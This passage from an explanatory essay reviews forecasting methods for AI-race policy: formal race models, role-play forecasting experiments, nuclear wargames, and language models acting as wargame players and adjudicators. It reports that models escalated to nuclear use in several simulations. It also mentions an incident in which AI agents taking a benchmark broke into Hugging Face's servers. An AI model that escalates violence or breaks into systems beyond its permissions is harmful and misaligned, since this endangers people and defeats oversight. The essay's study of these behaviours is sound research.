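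None of the accounts of the AI games includes numbers like these. Conditional forecasts can also remain useful when people misjudge when the condition will be met. Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. The experts had already estimated what the risk in 2028 would be if this happened (1.5%), so a government could use that estimate immediately.

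However, a conditional forecast reflects both what an event would cause and what it would reveal. In a separate project on what evidence would change people's minds about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an early warning in which AI systems take basic freedoms from many people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The experts thought AI was more than twice as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 if such an event happened by 2030 than if it did not.

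This surprised one reader, who pointed out that a warning might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect society to respond well to this kind of warning. In another of its studies, people worried about AI thought that warnings involving many deaths or great damage would lower the risk, mostly by provoking a reaction.

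A game can show how people respond to a disaster without giving them new evidence about how dangerous AI really is. Players can't infer the real danger from a disaster that organisers inject, because the organisers would have injected it however dangerous AI was.

The same confusion could affect a forecast about the treaty. If inspections happen only where trust is high, treaties with inspections hold 90% of the time and those without hold 20% of the time. That 70-point difference is larger than the real effect of inspections at either level of trust. A forecaster could avoid this by giving a separate probability for each cell of the table, but four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether teams have lied, whether inspectors have access, whether the presidency has changed parties and whether a guarantee of autonomy exists, already make 16 cells. Games can help forecasters choose which combinations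 to ask about, and may suggest conditions they hadn't thought of.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

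A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds. A credible guarantee of autonomy would lower *e*.

The danger depends on what the teams know. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that point the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. A close race is therefore dangerous, and a clear lead is safe. For two teams, when *μ* is at least 1 + *e*, the chance of disaster is *e*/*μ* − *e*²/3*μ*² with public information and (1 + *e*)²/3*μ*² if each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 2, the results are:

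| What teams know | High enmity (*e* = 1) | Low enmity (*e* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 12% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 10% |

Making capabilities public adds about 8 points of risk when enmity is high and removes about 2 when it is low. The same advice to share or conceal information could therefore be right for one pair of rivals and harmful for another.

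The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races.

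The result also depends on whether teams can respond to their rivals over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model they can't, because each team chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of that research. When the hazard is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the companies may either race or keep pace with safety research. When the hazard is high, it is no longer stable for both to race.

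Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. If a company that observes safety limits advances at half the speed of one that doesn't, racing in secret for 12 months produces a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. If the rival notices after three months, the lead is only six weeks. By this reasoning, Intelligence Rising makes cheating especially attractive, since a project that stays secret for one turn gets a two-year head start.

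A safety warning can give information to a rival. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic could build such a model. Ding (2026) modelled this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the model, a laboratory that has made more progress stays silent more often because it loses more if a rival speeds up.

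Rewarding laboratories for warnings can therefore make rivals speed up more often. In the part of the model where a rival sometimes speeds up after a warning, raising a laboratory's total benefit from reporting by half produces 1.5 times as many warnings, and each is 1.5 times as likely to make the rival speed up. The rival then speeds up 2.25 times as often. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce the chance that a public warning speeds up the rival. Facilitators could check their records to see whether companies moved researchers to more advanced AI after a competitor issued a warning.

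Hostility also affects how a state that is behind uses risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), such a state holds back unless it catches up, if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. This supports the idea that fear of the winner matters as well as fear of an accident. But the state in that model only chooses whether to deploy its own technology, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising can also bomb the leader's data centres.

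Models can show that an effect depends on enmity, luck or delay, which is hard to see in a few dozen games that differ in many ways at once. But a model contains only the choices its authors put in. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach, but their equations leave this out. None of these models includes a presidential election or an attack that nobody can trace. Games combine such events and let players respond in ways the designers did not foresee.

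Games could also test an interaction found in a model, if organisers ran enough of them. In the treaty example, the effect of inspections differs by 40 points depending on trust. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, organisers would need about 31 games for each of the four combinations of trust and inspections. That makes 124 games, nearly three times the 43 that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising reviewed. Running that many full games would be impractical, but organisers could use half-hour games that begin with a signed treaty. They would give each pair of teams a history of kept or broken promises, allow inspections or not, and let the teams decide whether to comply. All 124 sessions would take 62 hours, less than a third of the time that the 43 full games took.

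## Experiments on whether role play predicts decisions

Running 124 short games would show how players respond to inspections, but a government would learn about real treaties only if players decide roughly as real negotiators do. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Armstrong who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*) tested whether role players decide as the real parties did. They used real disputes that people were unlikely to recognise, usually with the names changed, and counted how often each forecasting method predicted the actual decision.

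*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with a case from business. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator, and a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would trade. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of simulations. They behaved so differently from how they expected such companies to behave that Contact ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the role play "had already foretold the future". A single success proves little, partly because companies have less reason to talk about role plays that misled them.

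### Eight disputes and five ways to forecast them

In the experiments, each role player received one role, such as a union negotiator or a finance director, and adopted it before reading about the dispute. The players then met as the real parties would have. In the newer role plays, they wore name badges, could withdraw for private talks and had up to about an hour. At the end, they chose from a short list the option that matched their group's decision, or the decision they thought it would have reached with more time. Other participants read the same material and picked the most likely option without role playing. Green calls this unaided judgement.

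The 2002 study covered six conflicts and included earlier results from Armstrong. In role plays, 933 people produced 158 forecasts, of which 64% were correct. Another 290 people made 207 forecasts using unaided judgement, and 28% were correct. Green also recruited 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. They made 99 forecasts, and 37% were correct.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one. Beforehand, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role play by novices, but role play was more accurate.

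A fourth method uses comparisons with past cases. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list similar conflicts, rate how similar each was and say which option its outcome resembled. They used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. The method was meant to stop experts from relying on one convenient comparison. Green and Armstrong cite an anecdote about Daniel Kahneman's team, which expected to finish a proposal for a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. A colleague who was asked about comparable projects had recalled that about 40% were never finished and the rest took at least seven years.

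The next table combines the two studies. It gives the percentage of correct forecasts, and "chance" means picking an option at random.

| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Experts using analogies | Students' role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
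| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| A telephone company makes a hostile bid for another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| A steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| An employee contests the downgrading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
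| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **46** | **62** |

Role play was more accurate than both the students' judgement and the game theorists in every dispute. Experts who used analogies were nearly as accurate as role play in three disputes but much less accurate in the other five. Their accuracy rose to 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. But the researchers didn't assign experts to methods at random, and people with that much relevant experience may have known more. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices, and the more experienced experts were no more accurate than the rest.

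Repeating a role play helped more. The most common result across the groups matched the real decision in seven of the eight disputes, whereas the game theorists' most common answer did so in three. Repetition can also reveal a risk worth preparing for, even when the most common result is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes role plays of a negotiation over journal royalties. Most ended in agreement, but 42% ended with the contract cancelled. Unaided judges had put the chance of cancellation at 12%, and the real parties did cancel.

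### Why acting might work better than thinking

Green attributes this to role players simulating a conflict instead of analysing it. A forecaster working alone has to guess what the union will demand, how management will respond and what the union will do next. A forecaster with a 70% chance of guessing each of five responses correctly has only a 17% chance of getting the whole sequence right. Role players do not have to work out the sequence in advance, because each reacts to what somebody has just said.

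Roles also change how people judge the facts. Green describes an experiment in which participants read identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair settlement. Before reading, half learned that they represented the complainant and half that they represented the defendant. The two groups' estimates differed. This bias is useful in a forecast if the real parties share it, because a neutral observer may expect a compromise that one side would never accept. In the artists' dispute, the game theorists most often forecast a compromise, but the government gave in to the artists.

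In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether people could predict decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in the other side's position, as advisers often recommend. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year university students. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

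Discussion without roles doesn't seem to be enough either, since collaboration did not improve the forecasts of experts who used analogies. But the sixth conflict in Green's first study complicates the explanation. A drug company's board decides what to do in a dispute over one of its products, and nobody plays the customers or the regulator. Role players predicted the decision 76% of the time and unaided judges 34%, so a group of people who share a role can improve a forecast even without an opponent to react to them. To separate the effect of sharing a role from that of facing an opponent, researchers could give roles to some individuals and some groups, leave others without roles, and add a live opponent for half of the groups with roles.

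### The objections and the replies

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample. Role play was more accurate than game theorists in all eight, which would happen only once in 256 times if the two were equally accurate, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the advantage is less certain. Role play beat students' judgement by an average of 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 45 points. Even this interval rests on the false assumption that the eight disputes are a random sample of conflicts.

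Other researchers suggested that the choice of conflicts might have been unfair to game theorists. In response, Green used three new disputes that resembled cases to which game theorists had applied their methods, such as a competitor entering a market or neighbours sharing a resource. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, but role players still achieved 63%.

Researchers may also have picked disputes with surprising endings, which would make unaided judgement look bad. Armstrong replied that role play removed about half of the judges' errors in both the easier and the harder disputes (48% and 50%). But both groups contain only disputes the researchers chose, so the comparison can't show what would happen with duller ones. The table gives some reason for concern. Its first three disputes come from Armstrong's early work, which drew on newspapers, a sports magazine and a book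 of marketing cases. Students judging those three were right 11% of the time, far below the 25% they would have got by guessing. In the five later disputes they were right 43% of the time, and role play's advantage shrank from 44 percentage points to 23. The share of errors that role play removed fell much less, from 49% to 41%. For an ordinary dispute, the gain is probably closer to 23 points than to 44.

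Armstrong left out the drug company dispute, the only one in which game theorists beat role players (84% to 76%). There was an earlier reason for the exclusion, since Armstrong had argued in 2001 that role play suits conflicts in which the parties interact. Still, the exclusion made role play look better by comparison, because it lowered the game theorists' score in the first study from 37% to 28%, no better than guessing.

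A more serious limitation is that forecasters chose from a list of only three to six outcomes, and for six of the eight disputes the researchers wrote that list after the conflict had ended. The role players in the newer sessions knew the options before they began, so the list may have guided their negotiations. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and in three disputes most of them thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Even so, the result doesn't depend on strict scoring. On a scale from 0 to 10, role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 for usefulness, compared with 4.3 for game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for random choices. Green called for more research on conflicts that are still unresolved.

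Green also accepts that the experiments tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. Five students who had taken courses in game theory rated the experts' explanations for signs that they had applied it, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. The experts may have built no formal models. The results therefore show only that people who know game theory don't forecast much better than other people when they rely on intuition, and don't show that mathematical models of an AI race forecast badly.

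All the comparisons Green could find in 2005 came from Green or Armstrong. Armstrong had supplied much of the data for the first study and arranged for the journal to promise publication if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong considered whether participants might have behaved as the researchers hoped, but replied that people in experiments mostly want to look good. That should have helped the game theorists, because Green had promised to publish their names. Armstrong also invited researchers who favour game theory to repeat the work. A successful repetition by sceptics would be more convincing than another dispute from the same team.

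### Wargames as experiments

Researchers who study nuclear war can't check their games against real decisions, as Green and Armstrong could with their role plays. Some instead run the same game with many groups, changing one condition between groups, and compare what the groups do.

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, is one of the largest efforts of this kind. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains how a team from American national laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, designed it. Three players govern the invented countries of Orange, Green and Purple on a map of hexagons. They can trade, form alliances, negotiate arms control or attack, and every capability has a fixed cost and effect. The designers wanted to know whether players become more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have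 "tailored" ones, such as precise weapons with a low yield. They assign starting conditions at random so that they can attribute differences between the groups to the weapons. Thousands of people have played, on a board or online, where the software records every move and message.

SIGNAL's designers used fixed rules because adjudicators can introduce bias and can't recreate exactly the same conditions. They invented countries because they wanted to see how players respond to a problem, rather than how players think China or Russia would respond. In exchange for this control, they gave up some of the immersion of a traditional wargame and the conversations with policymakers that many such games provide.

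A fixed penalty for a nuclear strike may make players too willing to order one, as it may have done in the RAND mathematicians' game in the 1950s. That would distort the number of strikes in SIGNAL, but comparing games with and without the new weapons can still be informative because the same rule applies to both. The comparison would mislead only if the rule affected one condition more than the other. Organisers of AI games may never agree on how dangerous to make the rushed launch of an AI system, but they could likewise keep that danger constant and see whether inspections change how many teams rush.

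Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, kept more of the discussion that SIGNAL leaves out. They ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team was the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a crisis with an equally strong "Other State" over a disputed region. Some teams learned they had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither. All this information was somewhat uncertain. The researchers looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, let lower commanders or machines launch them, or attacked the rival's nuclear forces.

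Schneider and colleagues found no immediate incentive for a vulnerable state to strike before it lost control of its weapons, although many scholars had predicted one. They were more worried about the teams that could hack their rival, because confidence in the hack encouraged attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams tended to protect themselves by delegating or automating launch decisions, which raises the risk of accidental war.

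With 115 teams, the study could detect only large effects. If half the teams without a hack attacked the rival's nuclear forces, the hack would have to raise or lower that share by about 26 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An interaction effect, in which the hack matters more to vulnerable teams, would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. Because every team governed the same country, the game is better evidence of how a cabinet reacts to a crisis than of how two cabinets react to each other.

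*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study, applied the method to AI in a series of crisis games in early 2023. Players with at least ten years of experience in national security faced a rival nuclear power. The organisers varied what players knew about how far the rival had built AI into its security institutions, and this had no observable effect on strategy. The effect may be small, or the study may have been unable to detect it. If there were ten groups per condition, to take an invented figure, the study would often miss even a difference of 50 percentage points. The games also treated AI as one more tool of a familiar kind of state, so the result is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a rival that was about to build a superintelligence.

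### Do the players have to be experts?

Armstrong advises choosing role players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's results suggest that the resemblance can be loose, since students with an hour and a few pages of text did well as generals and union leaders. In eight groups role-playing the steel dispute, Green made a "natural leader" the chairman and gave the financial roles to people good with numbers. Five of these groups predicted the decision, as did five of the nine groups in which Green assigned roles at random.

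Two of the 22 groups in the nurses' dispute were made up of professionals such as union negotiators, managers and mediators. They talked for an hour and a half, longer than the students, and hadn't agreed when Green stopped them. Both groups then said what decision they would have reached, and both matched the actual decision. But if student groups are right 80% of the time, two of them would both be right 64% of the time, so two groups are too few to show whether professionals predict better than students.

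It is also unclear how much expertise matters in games about war. Andrew Reddie, one of SIGNAL's designers, listed "elite" versus "non-elite" play among the open questions in slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict. Students can draw on ordinary life to play an angry nurse, but they have less to draw on when playing a national security adviser with ten minutes to decide whether a warning is real. The simplest test would be to run the same game with elite and non-elite players, randomly assign players within each group to different versions of the scenario, and see whether the change affects both groups in the same way.

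### What a game can be valid for

In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) make the general case for games as a research method. They think behaviour in games is closer to real behaviour than survey answers are, because players are more absorbed, experts can take part, and people decide in groups and face the results of their decisions. But they advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction.

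Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, finds a tension in this advice. If a game reveals what causes a decision, it should also improve estimates of what people will decide when that cause is present. A single game can't predict a crisis, but an experiment repeated many times could reasonably change how likely a researcher thinks a given response is. Green and Armstrong's results support Tecott's argument, at least for the kind of decisions they studied.

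Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, is more sceptical in other respects. No designer can make players feel what a leader would feel if millions of lives were at stake. Players may misjudge how an adversary thinks, and a finding may depend on the events that open the game. Adjudicators often work in a hurry and may push the story towards what they want players to learn. A designer who wants students to fear nuclear escalation may build a different game from one who wants to measure how likely escalation is.

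Games may also help by showing players possibilities they hadn't thought of, a benefit that hit rates don't measure. Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that however careful people are, they can't list things that would never occur to them. An opponent in a game can do one of those things. Green and Armstrong's experiments don't test this claim, because the list of possible answers always included the correct one. Someone could test it by asking experts to write down every outcome they can imagine, then running the game several times and having a separate panel judge whether any new outcomes are plausible.

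The wargame designers Peter Perla and Ed McGrady argued in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that a game affects its players because they live through a story in which their decisions matter. This would explain why players remember a game better than a briefing. But a vivid game is just as memorable if the facilitator got the facts wrong, so the argument supports using games to teach more than using them as evidence. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College argued in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that a game can reveal relationships planners had overlooked, but that analysts have to separate these from the effects of the game's simplifications. The relationships that remain are possibilities to investigate by other means.

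### From nurses and steelmakers to AI

Many disputes about AI resemble the ones that Green and Armstrong studied. A company and a regulator may argue over access to a new model, or employees may threaten to resign over a military contract. The parties are familiar institutions with recognisable aims, and they will decide within weeks. An official who wants to predict how such a dispute will end has good reason to have several groups act it out and to look at the spread of results. There is much less evidence for asking one analyst to "think like Beijing". The official may not need senior people for every session, which makes the exercise easier to repeat.

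Schneider and colleagues' finding about overconfidence may also apply to AI, because it depends more on how teams respond to a secret advantage than on the details of the technology. A government that believes its AI has found a way into a rival's networks would be in a similar position to the teams that could hack the other side's nuclear command.

The evidence is much weaker for a game such as Intelligence Rising, which covers a decade or more. Green's role players received an accurate description of a real situation shortly before the decision. In a long AI game, at most the first turn starts from such a description, and every later situation depends on earlier moves and the facilitator's rulings. If players had a 62% chance of matching reality in each of five successive decisions, they would get the whole sequence right about 9% of the time, even if every ruling were correct. That is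 far better than the 0.3% that a 31% success rate would produce, but too low to justify planning around one story.

The experiments also depended heavily on familiar technology. Everybody in the nurses' dispute knew what a strike was and roughly how much they could lose from one. Nobody knows how much a country would lose by coming second in developing RTAI, so players have to take the answer from the rules or the facilitator, and their decisions follow from it. Armstrong's advice on casting would require a player who at least loosely resembles a superintelligence, and no player does. Analogies have the same problem, because the experts who forecast well with them had lived through something similar.

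Researchers could narrow this gap by testing role play on AI disputes that are still open. They would list the possible outcomes in advance, with a space for "something else", and collect forecasts from analysts for comparison. Testing eight disputes, each with ten groups of six people, would need 480 players for about an hour each, fewer people than Schneider and colleagues recruited for one game.

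## Games played by language models

Green and Armstrong's method needs several groups of people for every dispute, and officials are harder to recruit than students. CSIS made an early case for using language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as some of the players. A Washington think tank struggles to get a general for a day, and a Chinese or Russian player with government links is even harder to find. A model is always available and can play a crisis hundreds of times in a few hours. Organisers can also write many opening situations instead of building an expensive event around one.

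CSIS also hoped that automated games would produce better records. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported barriers to getting data from military wargames and found that the armed services had no standard qualifications for the people who run them. An automated game can log every instruction and move so that somebody else can run it again.

How much of this works depends on whether the model plays one side, advises a human player, writes injects or adjudicates. Its mistakes matter more when it adjudicates than when it advises, because players can't ignore a ruling the way they can ignore bad advice.

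### Models as players

Early studies tested whether language models would escalate conflicts. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models make decisions for rival nations. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), all five escalated, and the model not trained on human feedback escalated most. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive, and their decisions changed a great deal with the framing of the scenario. They also failed to reproduce the differences between human players.

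*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) gave the same Taiwan crisis to two National Security Council committees, one made up of people and the other of GPT-4. In the scenario, an American destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships were blocking its rescue. Because there was only one committee of each kind, any difference between them could have come from the particular people who attended.

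Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran much longer contests. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides chose their actions at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action had been replaced that it was an accident.

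In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the results, Payne reports that models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game. Large attacks on cities happened a couple of times by accident and once on purpose. After one side used a battlefield weapon, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model picked any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

Human players in the old MIT games used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games. But no people played Payne's game, so the difference may come from the game rather than the players. Every contest in Payne's game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, which leaves little room for a settlement that both sides can accept.

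The models also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but six of its eight with a deadline. It usually avoided escalation in the open-ended games, and its opponents learned to rely on that, but it sometimes launched a sudden and devastating nuclear attack when there was a deadline. An analyst who watched only the open-ended games would have mistaken it for a pacifist. The scenarios also had different stakes, so the deadline may not fully explain these differences.

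### Where the escalation comes from

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a game in which language models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers in a border dispute. Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected the models to escalate, but at first they didn't. When both sides set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides ended the dispute without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

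League and Dawson suspect that the goal given to the models affected escalation more than the choice of model did. Payne attributes the escalation to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. If League and Dawson are right, the rules of the games caused much of the escalation in the earlier studies.

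They ran each version only a few times, though, and their game differed from Payne's in another way. Their players wrote their own moves, which makes it what Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) call an open-ended wargame in *Shall We Play a Game?*. Payne's players chose from a list, and seeing a nuclear launch on a list may give players the idea of choosing it.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate these explanations. It would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary whether the players or the game set the goals and whether moves are free or chosen from a list. They think a few hundred runs would be enough, which no organiser could afford with human teams. With 400 runs, 100 for each combination, and nuclear use in about half of them, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point effect of goals. An interaction between goals and moves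 would have to be about 28 points to be detected.

### A model in Russia's seat

Instructions can also restrain a model. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. Over five turns covering about a day, the model weighed Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before each decision.

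When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also halted exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video that presented Norway as the aggressor. Some attachés wanted to keep pushing and others feared losing the public argument, a dilemma that a human opponent would have done well to create.

The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised much of this behaviour but found the model too calm. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it raised pressure in small steps whatever NATO did. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian aim. The experts expected the Kremlin to take more sudden risks and to fear humiliation more.

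The model's restraint probably came largely from its instructions, which subtracted points for escalation and described Russia's institutions without giving Putin a personality. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, while this model never threatened to, so it makes little sense to generalize about how AI players behave.

Wolfe's evidence is expert opinion about a single game, with no human Russian team for comparison. A better test would have experts rate a mix of human and model moves without knowing which were which.

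### Advisers and writers of injects

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, have tried models mainly as advisers, though their system, Snow Globe, can fill all four jobs. In April 2025 six people used it to plan a response to an international crisis. Each had an AI assistant and picked its character from a set that included a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Strategist.

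*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters of the players who answered the survey learned of a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All the respondents thought that their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, the most experienced with AI, asked an assistant for its sources.

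AI assistants can narrow the range of choices players make in a game, even when players like them. In tests with a small model, Mistral 7B, the assistants often favoured negotiation when it didn't fit their assigned character. A larger model did this less. An early attempt to tailor assistants to individual players produced assistants that behaved much alike. If every team takes advice from the same model, agreement between the teams is weaker evidence of what people would decide on their own.

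Snow Globe can also write injects in response to what players do. Brennan and colleagues regard a model's tendency to invent things as an advantage for this task, because someone has to make up events in an imaginary country. But writing injects this way loses the main strength of RAND's exercises, which is that every group faces the same second turn. Organisers who want to compare groups could have the model write the injects before play begins.

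### Models as adjudicators

Adjudication takes up much of the time in a rule-heavy game. A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed it up during the 2026 academic year, according to the college's journal, War Room (2026). Daniel Epstein of Monash University tested how consistent language models are as adjudicators. The test game covers the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

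*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) had different adjudicators rule again on 378 actions from nine games. The players followed a script and every die roll stayed the same, so only the adjudicator could change a result. In one case, a player gave an action a 60% chance of success and the 20-sided die showed 10. Under the rulebook, 60% meant a target of 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

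Epstein then gave each model the same actions a second time. The table shows how many results changed.

| Adjudicator | Model adjusts the rulebook's target | Model sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

With 42 actions per game, repeating the adjudication with Opus 5 would change about one result per game when the model starts from the rulebook, and about seven when it doesn't. In a live game, each changed result would also affect what the players did next. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more results than the models' inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

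The overall success rate can hide changes to individual results. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, but the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed with every repeat.

A consistent adjudicator can still be wrong. The rulebook always gives the same answer, but it gave actions an average 74% chance of success when the players had claimed only 59%. Epstein wants organisers to publish how their adjudication worked, how often the adjudicator disagrees with itself, and how many rulings support each conclusion. Organisers could measure human facilitators the same way by sending several of them the same list of moves.

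### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand observations

League and Dawson compare an automated game to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which reads too high by the same amount every time the customer weighs the steak. Suppose real leaders would use a nuclear weapon in 20% of crises of a certain kind, but one combination of model, prompt and adjudicator produces nuclear use in 60%. A thousand runs would give an estimate of about 60%, with a margin of error of 3 points. More runs would narrow that margin but leave the estimate about 40 points too high.

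Running several set-ups helps more than repeating one. In another invented example, nuclear weapons are used in an average of 50% of runs across all reasonable set-ups, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between set-ups. A thousand runs of one set-up would estimate that average about as precisely as six independent observations, while a hundred runs spread over ten set-ups would be equivalent to about 41. Organisers could use models from different developers and vary the prompt and even its language. League and Dawson cite research in which models gave answers more favourable to the government of a country with a controlled press when prompted in that country's language, so a model playing Beijing may behave differently in Mandarin.

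Ten models may still share a bias, because they learn from many of the same texts. Variation between runs can conceal this, since varied answers from a single model may look like a range of opinions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) deals with how much a model's decisions differ from one run to the next. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising also shared their rules and facilitators, but they had different players.

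The shared bias matters less when the game is meant to study the model itself. Panda and Reddie (War on the Rocks, 2026) call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames study how people think. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about human wars, but they expect people to make future decisions with AI. A ministry that plans to take advice from a model therefore has good reason to test that exact model in many games.

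As with SIGNAL's fixed rules, a bias shared by two conditions can cancel out when organisers compare them. Zhu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), using three published experiments on foreign policy judgements. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. In another, people judged a proposal that came either from their own side or from an adversary. The third tested whether people saw a harmful military incident as deliberate.

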